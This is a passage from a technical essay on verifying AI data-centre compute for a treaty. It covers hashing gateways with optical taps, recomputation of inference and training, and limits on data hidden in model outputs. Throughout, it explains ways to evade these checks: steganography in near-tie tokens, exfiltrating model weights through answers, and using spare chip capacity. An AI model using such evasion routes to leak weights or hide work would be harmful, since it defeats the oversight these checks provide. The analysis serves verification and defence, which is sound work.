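One hash can cover a group of packets. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. The prover has to keep an index of where these divisions fall, because answering a challenge to the first hash requires both requests and the exact parts of both answers that the hash covers. Larger groups mean fewer hashes but more recomputation per challenge, so checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would mean recomputing the whole month.

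Incoming requests take the same path in reverse. The gateway hashes them, but it does not limit what a prover could hide in them, since customers can write whatever they like. The verifier has to assume that secret instructions can get in, and concentrate on preventing the results from leaving.

### How each side checks the other's device

The gateway poses risks to both parties because the verifier's hash processor handles every customer's conversation, and the prover might tamper with the equipment so that some packets go unrecorded. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls network taps a critical point of failure for both sides. The later design relies on optical splitters instead of a processor that both sides trust.

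An optical splitter is a small glass component that diverts a fixed share of the light in one fibre into another. It runs no software. Whoever receives the diverted light can read everything sent through the fibre. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents them from sending anything back.

The prover puts a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes and recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic. If they all match, the verifier has received nothing except the correct hashes. The hashes also pass through a device that the prover controls, which evens out their timing so that the verifier's processor can't use it to signal. The verifier has a splitter after that device to confirm that the prover hasn't altered any hashes. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests another pair of splitters, before and after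 the gateway, so that the prover can confirm that the gateway isn't editing customers' text.

The random numbers for the headers need similar care, because whoever chose them could hide messages in them. The two sides generate them jointly:

1. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Both sides reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
3. The gateway combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

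The result is random if at least one side picked its number at random, and the commitments stop either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's. The parties prepare these numbers in bulk and the gateway uses them in a fixed order, so both sides know which number belongs in each field and can check the outgoing packets through their splitters.

Hashes can still reveal text that is easy to guess. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable template, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could try 5.2 × 10^20 possibilities in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to recover nearly seven tokens in a row. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each template, or hashing around 100 packets together.

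### What the hashes prove

Once the prover produces data matching a timestamped hash, the verifier knows that this record crossed the boundary at that time and that nobody has altered it since. The hash doesn't show what the record meant. The same 32 bytes could represent homework help or part of a forbidden model. To find out, the verifier has to issue a challenge. Even readable text may contain hidden data, and the verifier can't rule this out until recomputation confirms that the declared model produced the text. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, model outputs from 200,000 accelerators could carry about 40 megabits of hidden data per second.

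The record also contains nothing about work whose results stay inside the data centre. A prover could train a forbidden model for 90 days without sending any of it through a tapped cable. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the taps prevent the prover from removing the results but do not directly prevent the secret work.

Controlling what leaves the data centre is largely enough to enforce a rule about which models a state may offer to the public. It is much less useful for enforcing a limit on training compute, because the violation is complete before anything leaves. A state that then withdrew from the treaty could remove the finished model almost immediately.

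The verifier can partly close this gap by combining the gateway's record with compute accounts. Suppose a data centre could produce at most 4 × 10^8 tokens per second, and the record contains an average of 3 × 10^8. If random challenges confirm that the recorded work is genuine, about a quarter of the centre's capacity remains for anything else. However, the maximum depends on the model and the software, so a prover with more efficient software than it admits to has more spare capacity than the verifier thinks. Demand also varies over the day, so even an honest prover will have substantial idle time to explain.

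Encryption can also complicate recording, because some data centres encrypt traffic all the way to the servers. The gateway then hashes the encrypted packets, and the prover stores the keys so that it can answer challenges. The prover can't do this if the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment, which hides them from the data centre's operator by design, so the gateway is hard to combine with that kind of hardware. Cankaya's research note describes such encryption as the exception in today's AI clusters, but Nvidia is making it more common. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, he lists encrypted traffic as a potential obstacle for network taps.

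### How much data there is to keep

To be able to answer challenges, the prover has to keep everything the gateway hashed. For the centre with 200,000 accelerators, each generating 2,000 tokens per second with 200 bytes of packaging, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 80 GB per second,

or about 7 PB (7 million gigabytes) a day. Over 90 days, the archive would grow to more than 600 PB.

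Most of this traffic is packaging around the answers. Identifying a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes only 18 bits, so the answers alone take up almost 90 times less space. The table compares the possible records for this centre.

| Record | Who keeps it | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one token per template | Prover | 80 GB | 6.9 PB |
| Answers, ten tokens per template | Prover | About 10 GB | 0.8 PB |
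| Bare token numbers | Prover | 0.9 GB | 78 TB |
| One hash per token | Verifier | 12.8 GB | 1.1 PB |
| One hash per 100 tokens | Verifier | 128 MB | 11 TB |
| One combined hash per second | Verifier | 32 bytes | 2.8 MB |
| Total FLOP, reported every 90 days | Verifier | n/a | 8 bytes per report |

A prover that keeps token numbers instead of the original packets needs a rule that rebuilds those packets exactly, because one wrong character changes the hash. It would also have to store details such as the time of each packet, unless the parties simplify the template.

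Hashing every token separately makes little sense, because each hash is 14 times as large as the token number it protects. A reader commenting on *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering firm Amodo's account of its experiments, suggested combining the hashes into trees. If the gateway built one Merkle tree per second, the verifier would need to store only 2.8 MB a day, leaving almost all the storage for byte-level checking to the prover. To open a single record, the prover would supply about 29 neighbouring hashes, less than 1 KB in total.

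The storage appendix by Cankaya and colleagues assumes 100,000 accelerators, which halves the volume to 40 GB per second, or 1,260 PB a year. At about €500 for a 28 TB hard drive, they put the cost at €22.5 million. The larger centre would need about €45 million of drives for a year's traffic. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with 200,000 accelerators, cost $9.3 billion according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Cankaya's research note, so the drives would add about 0.5%. That excludes the servers to run them, electricity and spare copies. The prover would want spare copies because a failed drive could look like destroyed evidence, but the drives for three copies would still cost less than 2% of what the data centre cost.

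The appendix treats customers' requests as negligible, which seems too optimistic. Its pessimistic case has 20 tokens of input for every token of output. At the research note's average of four bytes per token, the requests add 80 bytes per output token, which makes the archive 40% larger. With ten tokens per template, the requests take up about three times as much space as the answers. Much of this input is probably earlier conversation that the customer's software resends with each new question, and the prover could store that once.

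Cankaya's research note estimates the boundary traffic of a centre this size at about 600 Gb/s, close to the 640 Gb/s (80 GB per second) above. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on throughput figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Neither includes traffic such as software updates or training data transfers, and Cankaya had no measurements from real AI data centres. In his team's tests, image generation produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as language models, but text reaches a similar volume once every token has its own packaging, so image generation may matter less than that ratio suggests.

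### Taps further inside

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and traffic between machines inside it "east-west". A verifier could tap both. Cankaya's research note compares the options and estimates the cost of parts as a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Place of the taps | Traffic they capture | Work they miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Requests, answers, commands to the cluster | Anything that sends no results out | Under 0.01% |
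| Links to storage | Datasets, model weights, saved stages of training | Extra use of a declared model | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between pods | Gradients of large training runs | Anything within one pod | About 0.2% |
| Links between racks in a pod | Also the traffic of models split across racks | Anything within one rack | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper links within a rack | Traffic between neighbouring chips | Work on a single chip | No estimate |

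Recording traffic is cheapest at the boundary because so little data crosses it. Even allowing for 100 times more traffic than he expects, Cankaya estimates that it would take about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Installing and protecting the taps would cost extra.

Storage taps would help detect a forbidden model when the chips load it. Cankaya thinks the taps could hash all the traffic, though the prover might have to delay some transfers so that its storage links do not all run at full speed at once.

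The links between chips carry far too much data to record in full, so one proposal is to record random samples. A splitter on every link would feed an optical switch, which would connect one link at a time to the recording equipment. The prover couldn't predict which link would come next. For a group of 256 accelerators, worth about $12 million including its share of the building, the equipment would cost about $25,000 and record roughly 0.01% of the traffic. Even a small sample is useful, because one captured set of gradients reflects the work on a whole batch of training examples.

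Splitters also weaken the signal that continues along the fibre, and fast links can tolerate little loss of light. Using Meta's measurements of its own network, Cankaya expects that diverting even a tenth of the light would measurably increase failures. Existing links may need new transceivers. Some Google pods send light both ways through the same fibre, which makes splitting harder. These pods contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so taps between them could miss an entire frontier training run.

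Copper cables can't be split passively. Tapping them would require the maker of the switches or signal boosters to modify its products, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year. As manufacturers connect more chips by copper within a rack, optical taps capture less of the traffic between chips. He therefore expects the boundary and storage taps to become more important.

The supply of optical switches is another constraint. At one switch per 256 accelerators, a world stock equivalent to 100 million H100s would need about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya suggests starting at the boundary, adding storage taps over the following months or year, and building up the rest over several years.

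Training across several sites creates a different problem because gradients cross each site's boundary. In the discussion under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya calls this case tricky because the traffic is enormous and the cables between sites are hard to secure. He hopes that larger data centres will make such training unnecessary. A treaty could also ban it, but developers could then no longer use their smaller sites for large runs.

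### From a design to working hardware

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in Python but have not built it. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, and the large centre's boundary traffic is about 16,000 times greater. They argue that the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record and timestamp trades, and other researchers have rewritten packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. But those systems don't have to satisfy two hostile parties at once. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small demonstration would take a few engineers several months.

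In the closest hardware test so far, Amodo tried to hash all the traffic on a single 400 Gb/s link. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with artificial traffic when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 512 bytes or shorter. Amodo also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, but the card's built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 Gb/s. Amodo has left reprogrammable chips, which Cankaya and colleagues prefer, for future work.

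Packets that carry one token each are only about 200 bytes long, a size range in which Amodo's server failed. Putting ten tokens in each template would cut the centre's traffic to 40 million packets per second. The server handled about 33 million per second at 1,500 bytes, so two or three such servers might be enough for the boundary. Amodo considers servers impractical for schemes that record more than 10,000 links, which would include most schemes that tap the links between chips.

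Choosing a hash function is harder. The two fastest functions in Amodo's tests, AES-GMAC and SipHash, require a secret key and protect against forgery by someone who doesn't know it. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the prover needs the key to recompute every hash, and neither function is designed to stop someone with the key from finding two records with the same hash. The verifier could release the key later, but then the prover would learn too late if the hash fibre had carried something other than the hashes. BLAKE3 needs no key and suits the design better, but it kept up with the link only when packets were 9,000 bytes long.

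Cankaya's research note estimates that a mid-range reprogrammable chip could compute SHA-3, another unkeyed hash, at about 400 Gb/s. The estimate combines results from published circuits, and nobody has yet tested it in a gateway. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays, but it is not a recording gateway.

### The sealed building

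The design assumes that data can leave the data centre only through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave enforcing this to others. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that data could plausibly leave by another route even if every fibre has a tap. MIRI looks for defences that inspectors could add to existing buildings.

The routes differ greatly in capacity. Radio emissions from computer memory, among the fastest wireless leaks Cankaya found in published experiments, carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres and 100 over seven. At 1,000 bits per second, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to get out, while an overlooked 100 Gb/s cable would carry it in 80 seconds. Inspecting cables and checking what people carry out therefore matter far more than blocking radio signals. A data centre with no legitimate wireless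 equipment can also block those signals cheaply by jamming them.

Cankaya estimates that secretly extracting 0.1% of the text produced by 100,000 accelerators would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second, at least 1,600 times the 1,000 bits per second that the radio leak can carry. But at 18 bits per token, the leak could still carry more than 50 tokens per second, easily enough for the conclusions of a secret research project. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no design can stop every bit from leaking, and they want other checks on the chips themselves to catch secret work whose results are small.

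Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover who disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about 1 kilobit a day over the tapped cables. In a research note, Cankaya guesses that strict rules on formats and timing could limit all hidden traffic through the boundary to around 100 bits per second. He regards whether this holds for real traffic as the most important open question in judging if boundary taps are enough by themselves.

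Sealing the building is also the most intrusive part of the scheme. The gateway gives the verifier only hashes, but someone has to search the site for hidden cables and transmitters and keep watching it afterwards. The prover would have to admit a rival's inspectors or their cameras, and the inspectors would be searching a building that the prover designed.

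## Recomputing samples of inference

To find out which model produced the text behind one of the gateway's hashes, the verifier has a checking machine repeat the declared computation and compare the results.

### One challenged request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a lease. Six weeks later, the verifier challenges the hash that covers the answer, and the prover has to retrieve:

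- the full prompt, including any instructions that the prover's own software added
- the model's weights
- the settings for choosing tokens, including a number called the random seed
- a record of how the chips ran the request, such as how many other requests they processed alongside it
- the answer itself

The checking machine first hashes the prompt and the answer to confirm that they match the gateway's record. It also hashes the weights, because the prover could otherwise swap in a different model. It then runs the model and compares the output with the recorded answer. All of this can happen inside a sealed facility, so the verifier doesn't need to see the lease or the weights.

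The machine needs the seed because chatbots choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, then draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to the score, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "ends" scores 5.0 and "expires" scores 4.6. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1 and the temperature is 1, the totals are 5.2 and 5.7, so vLLM picks "expires". A fixed formula generates the random numbers from the seed, so anyone with the same seed and scores will get the same answer.

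Because the machine already has the recorded answer, it can process all the tokens in one pass and obtain the scores at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts this at three to five times the speed of generating the text. Using the recorded answer also stops one small difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison, because a machine that wrote a fresh answer and chose one different word would probably write something different from there on.

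### Why honest runs can disagree

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it gets

100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100, and then 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, again rounded to 100.

If it adds the small numbers first, it gets

0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, rounded to 101.

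An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers for each value it calculates, and it splits the work among many small units. It can add the numbers in different orders, none of them wrong, depending on the chip's design, the software version and the number of requests in the batch (the group the chip processes together).

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the text when two tokens are almost equally likely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab turned off random token selection, gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers.

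A verifier who can't reproduce the rounding has to accept either token in a near tie. The prover can use each such choice to hide one bit of data in ordinary-looking text, a technique known as steganography. These bits can add up, because a large data centre generates hundreds of millions of tokens per second.

For an ordinary customer, approximate matching may be good enough. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts a result if each step of the computation stays within error limits measured across four types of GPU. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case allowed by the rules of computer arithmetic. No attempt to change a model's result succeeded within the measured limits, while up to 2.4% succeeded within the worst-case limits. This protects a customer who wants the right answer, but it doesn't measure how much hidden data could fit within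 the limits, which a treaty verifier would need to know. Some disputes also go to a committee with an honest majority, which two rival states would struggle to assemble.

### Scoring the differences

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each recorded token is from the one that the checking machine would have picked. Their score is the gap between the two totals:

gap = (score + temperature × random number) for the machine's token − the same sum for the recorded token.

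If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the record says "ends" in the example above, the gap is 5.7 − 5.2 = 0.5. Rounding differences alone rarely produce a gap that large, while a different model produces many such gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

The tests used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For each setup, the models answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens each. The honest setups used H200 and A100 GPUs, alone or in groups of four. Each altered setup had one thing wrong, such as weights compressed to 4 bits, an 8-bit cache of the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, or the wrong seed.

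The table gives the results for the 30-billion-weight model, which was the hardest case. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered setup scores higher than one from an honest setup, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What was wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
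| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Compression matters to a treaty because it frees memory and computing time. A prover who declares full-precision inference but runs a 4-bit copy has spare capacity for other work. One answer of average length, around 600 tokens, would usually expose the 4-bit copy. Detecting an 8-bit cache would take several answers, so a single challenge would not be decisive, although the sampling rule assumes it would be.

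When the checking machine used the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. A verifier relying on this method should therefore own a few of each type of chip the prover declares.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method, in which the prover saves a compressed copy of some of the model's internal values as it runs. Two tokens were then enough to detect the 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The storage needed depends on the hardware. To detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999, the prover had to save 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes when the prover used A100s. For the centre with 200,000 accelerators, which generates 4 × 10^8 tokens per second, that is about 10 TB a day with H200s and 250 TB with A100s, compared with 78 TB a day for the tokens themselves.

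However, internal values show only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A prover could have the model process any text, so the verifier still has to check the choice of tokens to rule out hidden data.

Innocent differences in setup can look like cheating. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies offering the same 8-billion-weight Llama model. Two companies' results fitted the number formats they advertised, and the other three differed more. Two of these three used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A treaty declaration would have to specify the prompt template and similar details so that the verifier doesn't spend its time investigating innocent differences.

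### How much an accepted answer can hide

AI companies have their own reasons to worry about data hidden in answers. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, because model weights are much larger than ordinary text. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that inference servers now send out around 1 TB of tokens a day, which a company can't block without shutting down the service. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide the weights in the answers.

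*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calculates the most hidden data that such an attacker could get past a check. At each position, the checking machine counts the tokens that it would accept. A position with only one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, a position with two can carry one bit, and a position with eight can carry three bits. Adding these up gives a limit that holds however clever the attacker is.

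The experiments used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each, on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that limit, a 1 TB model that would otherwise leak in a day would take more than 200 days.

Rinberg and colleagues give the accompanying false-positive rate as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in the introduction. If the rate is per token, a 600-token answer would contain about six false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 17 would contain any.

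The slowdown also looks less reassuring for a centre that generates 78 TB of tokens a day. Without checks, 1 TB of hidden data could leave in 19 minutes. With a 200-fold slowdown, it would take a little over two and a half days.

Rinberg and colleagues obtain a tighter limit by assuming that the person receiving the hidden data doesn't know the seeds. Only about 2% of the tokens in their experiments were near ties, usually between two candidates, which comes to about 0.02 bits per token. The assumption about seeds suits a company whose servers have been hacked better than it suits a treaty, where the prover knows its own seeds and could share them with an outside accomplice. The 2% figure also comes from ordinary conversations and could be higher for prompts that an adversary picked.

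All of these limits depend on a complete log, no other way for data to leave and a trustworthy checking machine. A treaty would have to provide those conditions through the gateway, the search of the building and the checking facility.

### Matching every bit

If the checking machine could reproduce the prover's rounding exactly, it would not need to tolerate near ties. Cankaya's work on bit-exact verification traced the disagreements between runs to their causes and found that nearly all of them are predictable. In most routines, the order of the additions never changes as long as the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. The exception is routines in which many parts of the chip add to a shared total as each one finishes, so the order depends on chance.

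He ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program, on rented Nvidia GPUs, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When he kept the conditions fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit. In one comparison, he ran the same model ten times on each of seven GPU products. Two versions of the H100 and an H200 gave identical results. Two versions of the A100 also matched each other, but their results differed from those of the H100. The verifier therefore needs a chip of the same generation, though not always the same product.

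The models included versions of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. Some models with heavily compressed weights gave different results each time. Cankaya traced this to routines that add to a shared total. For one Qwen model, switching to another available routine made the results repeatable.

For a result to be reproducible, the prover has to log five things besides the prompt and the sampling settings:

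1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the prover used
3. how the prover divided the model among its GPUs
4. the software versions and any custom routines
5. the size of the batch at each step

The first four rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per step. If the example centre processes requests in batches of 64, two bytes per step come to about 1 TB a day, just over 1% of the space the tokens take up.

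The verifier may not need GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. He compared it with real chips running Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights and 36 layers. On an A100, the program predicted all 71 million values that he checked in one layer's attention block, the part that relates each token to the others. It also reproduced a full pass through the model.

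The program doesn't yet cover everything a treaty would need. On an H100 with a 100-token text, Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine for one step, and 38% of that step's values differed. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips and only inference. The program also doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of today's leading models are of this type. His repeated runs on real GPUs included such models, and he expects the program to extend to them without new kinds of arithmetic.

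The reported tests of the program also process a whole text in one pass, whereas a chatbot generates its answer token by token. The two methods round numbers differently, so an exact check of a chatbot's answer would have to repeat the original steps instead of using the faster single pass.

### What exact matching adds

Exact matching can reveal facts about a computation that approximate matching misses. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 and compared each difference with the usual difference between the two chips. The wrong compression format produced 21 to 27 times the usual difference, but the wrong batch size produced about the same difference as the change of chip. A verifier using the other chip therefore could not have noticed the wrong batch size.

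Batch size matters because it shows how much work the chips did. When a chip generates text, it reads the weights from memory only once for the whole batch, so extra requests add little time. If a prover reports 32 requests in a batch and actually runs 64, half the work is undeclared.

Exact matching exposes many such false reports, but it can miss some. In Cankaya's tests, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same result, and batch size made no difference when the chips were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so even a perfect match doesn't reveal what those requests contained.

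Newer software may remove this evidence. DeepSeek uses routines for its V4 models that give the same result for every batch size. These routines make honest answers easier to reproduce, but they also prevent the verifier from inferring the batch size from the output. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require routines whose results depend on batch size. That requirement seems worth negotiating before developers build their systems around the batch-independent ones.

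The computing cost is modest. Cankaya takes 3,200 requests with an average of 6,000 tokens each, most of them in the prompt, and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Recomputing them takes

2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

Three large server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 if imitating the GPU's rounding makes the work ten times slower. With the same slowdown, 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would need about 2,750 processors. That is still very little compared with a centre that has 200,000 accelerators.

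But his 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64. If a prover's false records fill whole batches, the verifier has made only 50 independent picks, and the chance of catching a false share of 0.1% falls from 96% to about 5%. The verifier should pick every request from a different batch. This need not take more computation, because the content of the other requests in a batch doesn't affect the result, so a program that imitates the chip should be able to skip them.

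### Unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, turns these checks into a general limit on what can leave a data centre. A device like the gateway records commitments to all traffic, and the verifier challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The checking could happen in a sealed enclosure, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace it. The paper includes a plan for a prototype.

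The unexplained information in an output is the part that the permitted computation fails to predict. In bits, it is

−log₂(probability that the permitted computation gives to the output).

A token that the computation predicts with certainty contains no unexplained information. A token with a probability of one half contains 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth contains 3 bits. The verifier adds up the bits over the whole answer.

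This limits hidden data because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose a 600-token answer passes the check only if it has at most 0.1 unexplained bits per token, or 60 in total. Every acceptable answer then has a probability of at least 2^−60, so there can be at most 2^60 of them, and choosing among them can convey at most 60 bits. Rinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for their own test.

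The inputs must be ones that the device recorded at the time, because a prover who could invent a prompt afterwards could find one that seemed to explain almost any output. A prover who may pick any 64-bit seed for each answer could also, in principle, use that choice to send 64 bits of data, or about 0.1 bits per token for a 600-token answer. The two sides could avoid this by generating the seeds jointly, in the same way as the gateway's random numbers.

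For the centre with 200,000 accelerators, 0.1 unexplained bits per token allows

0.1 × 4 × 10^8 = 4 × 10^7 bits per second,

or 40 Mbit/s. That is 5 MB per second, so 1 TB takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. The first row of the table shows the rate if nobody checks the choice of tokens.

| Unexplained bits per token | Hidden data | Time for 1 TB | Time for 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 | 7 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 1 millisecond |
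| 0.1 | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.02 | 8 Mbit/s | 12 days | 1 second |
| 0.001 | 400 kbit/s | 230 days | 20 seconds |

The approximate method of Rinberg and colleagues is close to the second row. If their 0.5% is a share of the roughly 17 bits that identify a token, it equals just under 0.1 bits. To reach the last row, the permitted computation has to give each token an average probability of about 99.93%, compared with 93% for the second row. That probably requires exact or nearly exact matching.

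This improvement could decide whether the prover gets a stolen or forbidden 1 TB model out at all, because inspectors have many chances to notice something over 230 days and the model may be out of date by the time it arrives. The improvement makes hardly any difference for a small output. One megabyte, enough for a long research report or the design of a better training algorithm, gets out in seconds either way. Even at 100 bits per second, the limit that Cankaya hopes strict rules could impose on all hidden traffic, it would take less than a day.

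The table also applies only to answers that would pass a check. A prover could instead gamble that the verifier won't pick its false answers, which could carry the full 17.6 bits per token. Sending 1 TB that way takes about 4.5 × 10^11 tokens, or 0.015% of what the centre generates in 90 days. With 3,200 challenges over that period, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about 37%. With 32,000 challenges, it is 99%. A treaty meant to stop even a single model from leaving the centre therefore needs more challenges than one meant to detect misreported computing time, and exact matching can't make up for having too few.

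### Accounting for the rest of the chip's time

If the recomputed output matches, the verifier knows that this model produces it from this prompt and seed. The match doesn't rule out other work on the chips, such as training a model that never leaves the building.

Cankaya's system overview adds several checks. One ties each pass through a model to particular chips at a particular time, so the prover can't use the same declared work to account for the activity of two chips, and gaps become visible. The verifier can then compare the time each step took with the time it needed.

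Suppose a server with eight H100s runs a model with 405 billion weights, stored in one byte each. The server has to read all 405 GB to generate the next token for every request in the batch. At 3 TB per second for each chip, this takes

405 GB ÷ 24,000 GB per second ≈ 17 milliseconds.

If each customer gets a new token every 20 milliseconds, about 3 milliseconds of each step, or 16%, remain unexplained. This is an upper bound, because no real system reads its memory at full speed all the time.

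Arithmetic is harder to account for. With 64 requests in the batch, each step takes about 5.2 × 10^13 operations, which eight chips could perform in 6.5 milliseconds. Two-thirds of their arithmetic capacity is idle even when the memory is fully occupied. Undeclared work that rarely needs new data from memory, such as extra requests in the same batch, could use some of that idle capacity. Timing therefore can't replace an accurate record of batch sizes.

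A verifier can account for memory in a similar way. The eight chips have 640 GB between them. The weights take up 405 GB, and 64 conversations of 6,000 tokens take roughly 200 GB more, at about half a megabyte per token. That leaves 35 GB for anything undeclared, which is too little for a second large model. Training needs even more memory, at 16 bytes per weight, so a single server could train a model with only about 2 billion weights in the remaining space. To train a larger one, many servers would have to pool their spare memory, and taps or link limits might catch the traffic between them.

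The verifier can also test whether the remaining memory is free. Cankaya lists memory wiping and memory pinging among the possible methods. In a simple version, the verifier fills the spare memory with random data and later demands randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that still holds all of it has no room for anything else. Filling 35 GB over a 100 Gb/s link takes about three seconds.

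The deadline for answering has to be short enough that the prover can't keep the random data somewhere else and fetch it when asked. *notes on software based compute usage verification* analyses such tests with a simplified model in which the verifier has 100 times as much memory as the prover. The model also includes the speed of the connection between the two and the number of steps the prover's machine can perform per second. In a real data centre, the verifier would also have to account for disks, the servers' ordinary memory and neighbouring machines, all of which could hold the data. Honest operators would lose the use of the spare memory during the test.

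These checks work best against undeclared models and undeclared training, because both need memory of their own. They are much weaker against undeclared use of an approved model, whose weights are already loaded. An extra conversation of 6,000 tokens takes only about 3 GB, so 11 would fit in the spare 35 GB. Added to a declared batch of 64, they would make up about 15% of the server's work.

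## Recomputing segments of a training run

A verifier can check one chatbot answer without looking at any other, but each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To check step 50,000 from scratch, the verifier would have to repeat the 49,999 steps before it. If the prover regularly saves snapshots of the training state, called checkpoints, the verifier can spot-check the run by loading one checkpoint, repeating the training up to the next one and comparing the results.

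### From ownership disputes to treaties

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) outlined such a scheme, in which the verifier chooses the parts to check after the prover has hashed the record. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the idea to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief has only the final weights, while the owner can show how training produced them. Later proposals use much the same procedure:

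1. The prover saves a snapshot every so many steps. It also logs the code, the settings and the order in which the training used the data.
2. The prover commits to the record, and the verifier later challenges some segments, which are the stretches of training between neighbouring snapshots.
3. The verifier repeats the training in each segment and compares the resulting weights with the snapshot at its end.

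Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers for 78,000 steps each and measured how closely repeated training matched the original. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating a single step gave a distance of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of the smaller classifier, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave a distance of about 0.97. Tiny rounding differences had grown over the run, so the verifier has to check short segments.

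A genuine record of one run doesn't show what the prover's other chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore proposed tying the records to the chips. A chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the prover for the training record behind each hash. If the prover has no record that explains a hash, the chip probably took part in an undeclared run.

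The number of inspections is manageable. If each chip stores one hash every ten days on average and the treaty's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, Shavit's formula gives roughly 150 inspected chips a year for a centre with 200,000 H100s. That gives a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the threshold within 30 days of its end. But the scheme needs firmware that the prover can't replace, so it has the same trust problem as other hardware that reports on itself. Shavit also left open how to verify the records when a state might use more compute to forge a record than it used for the original run.

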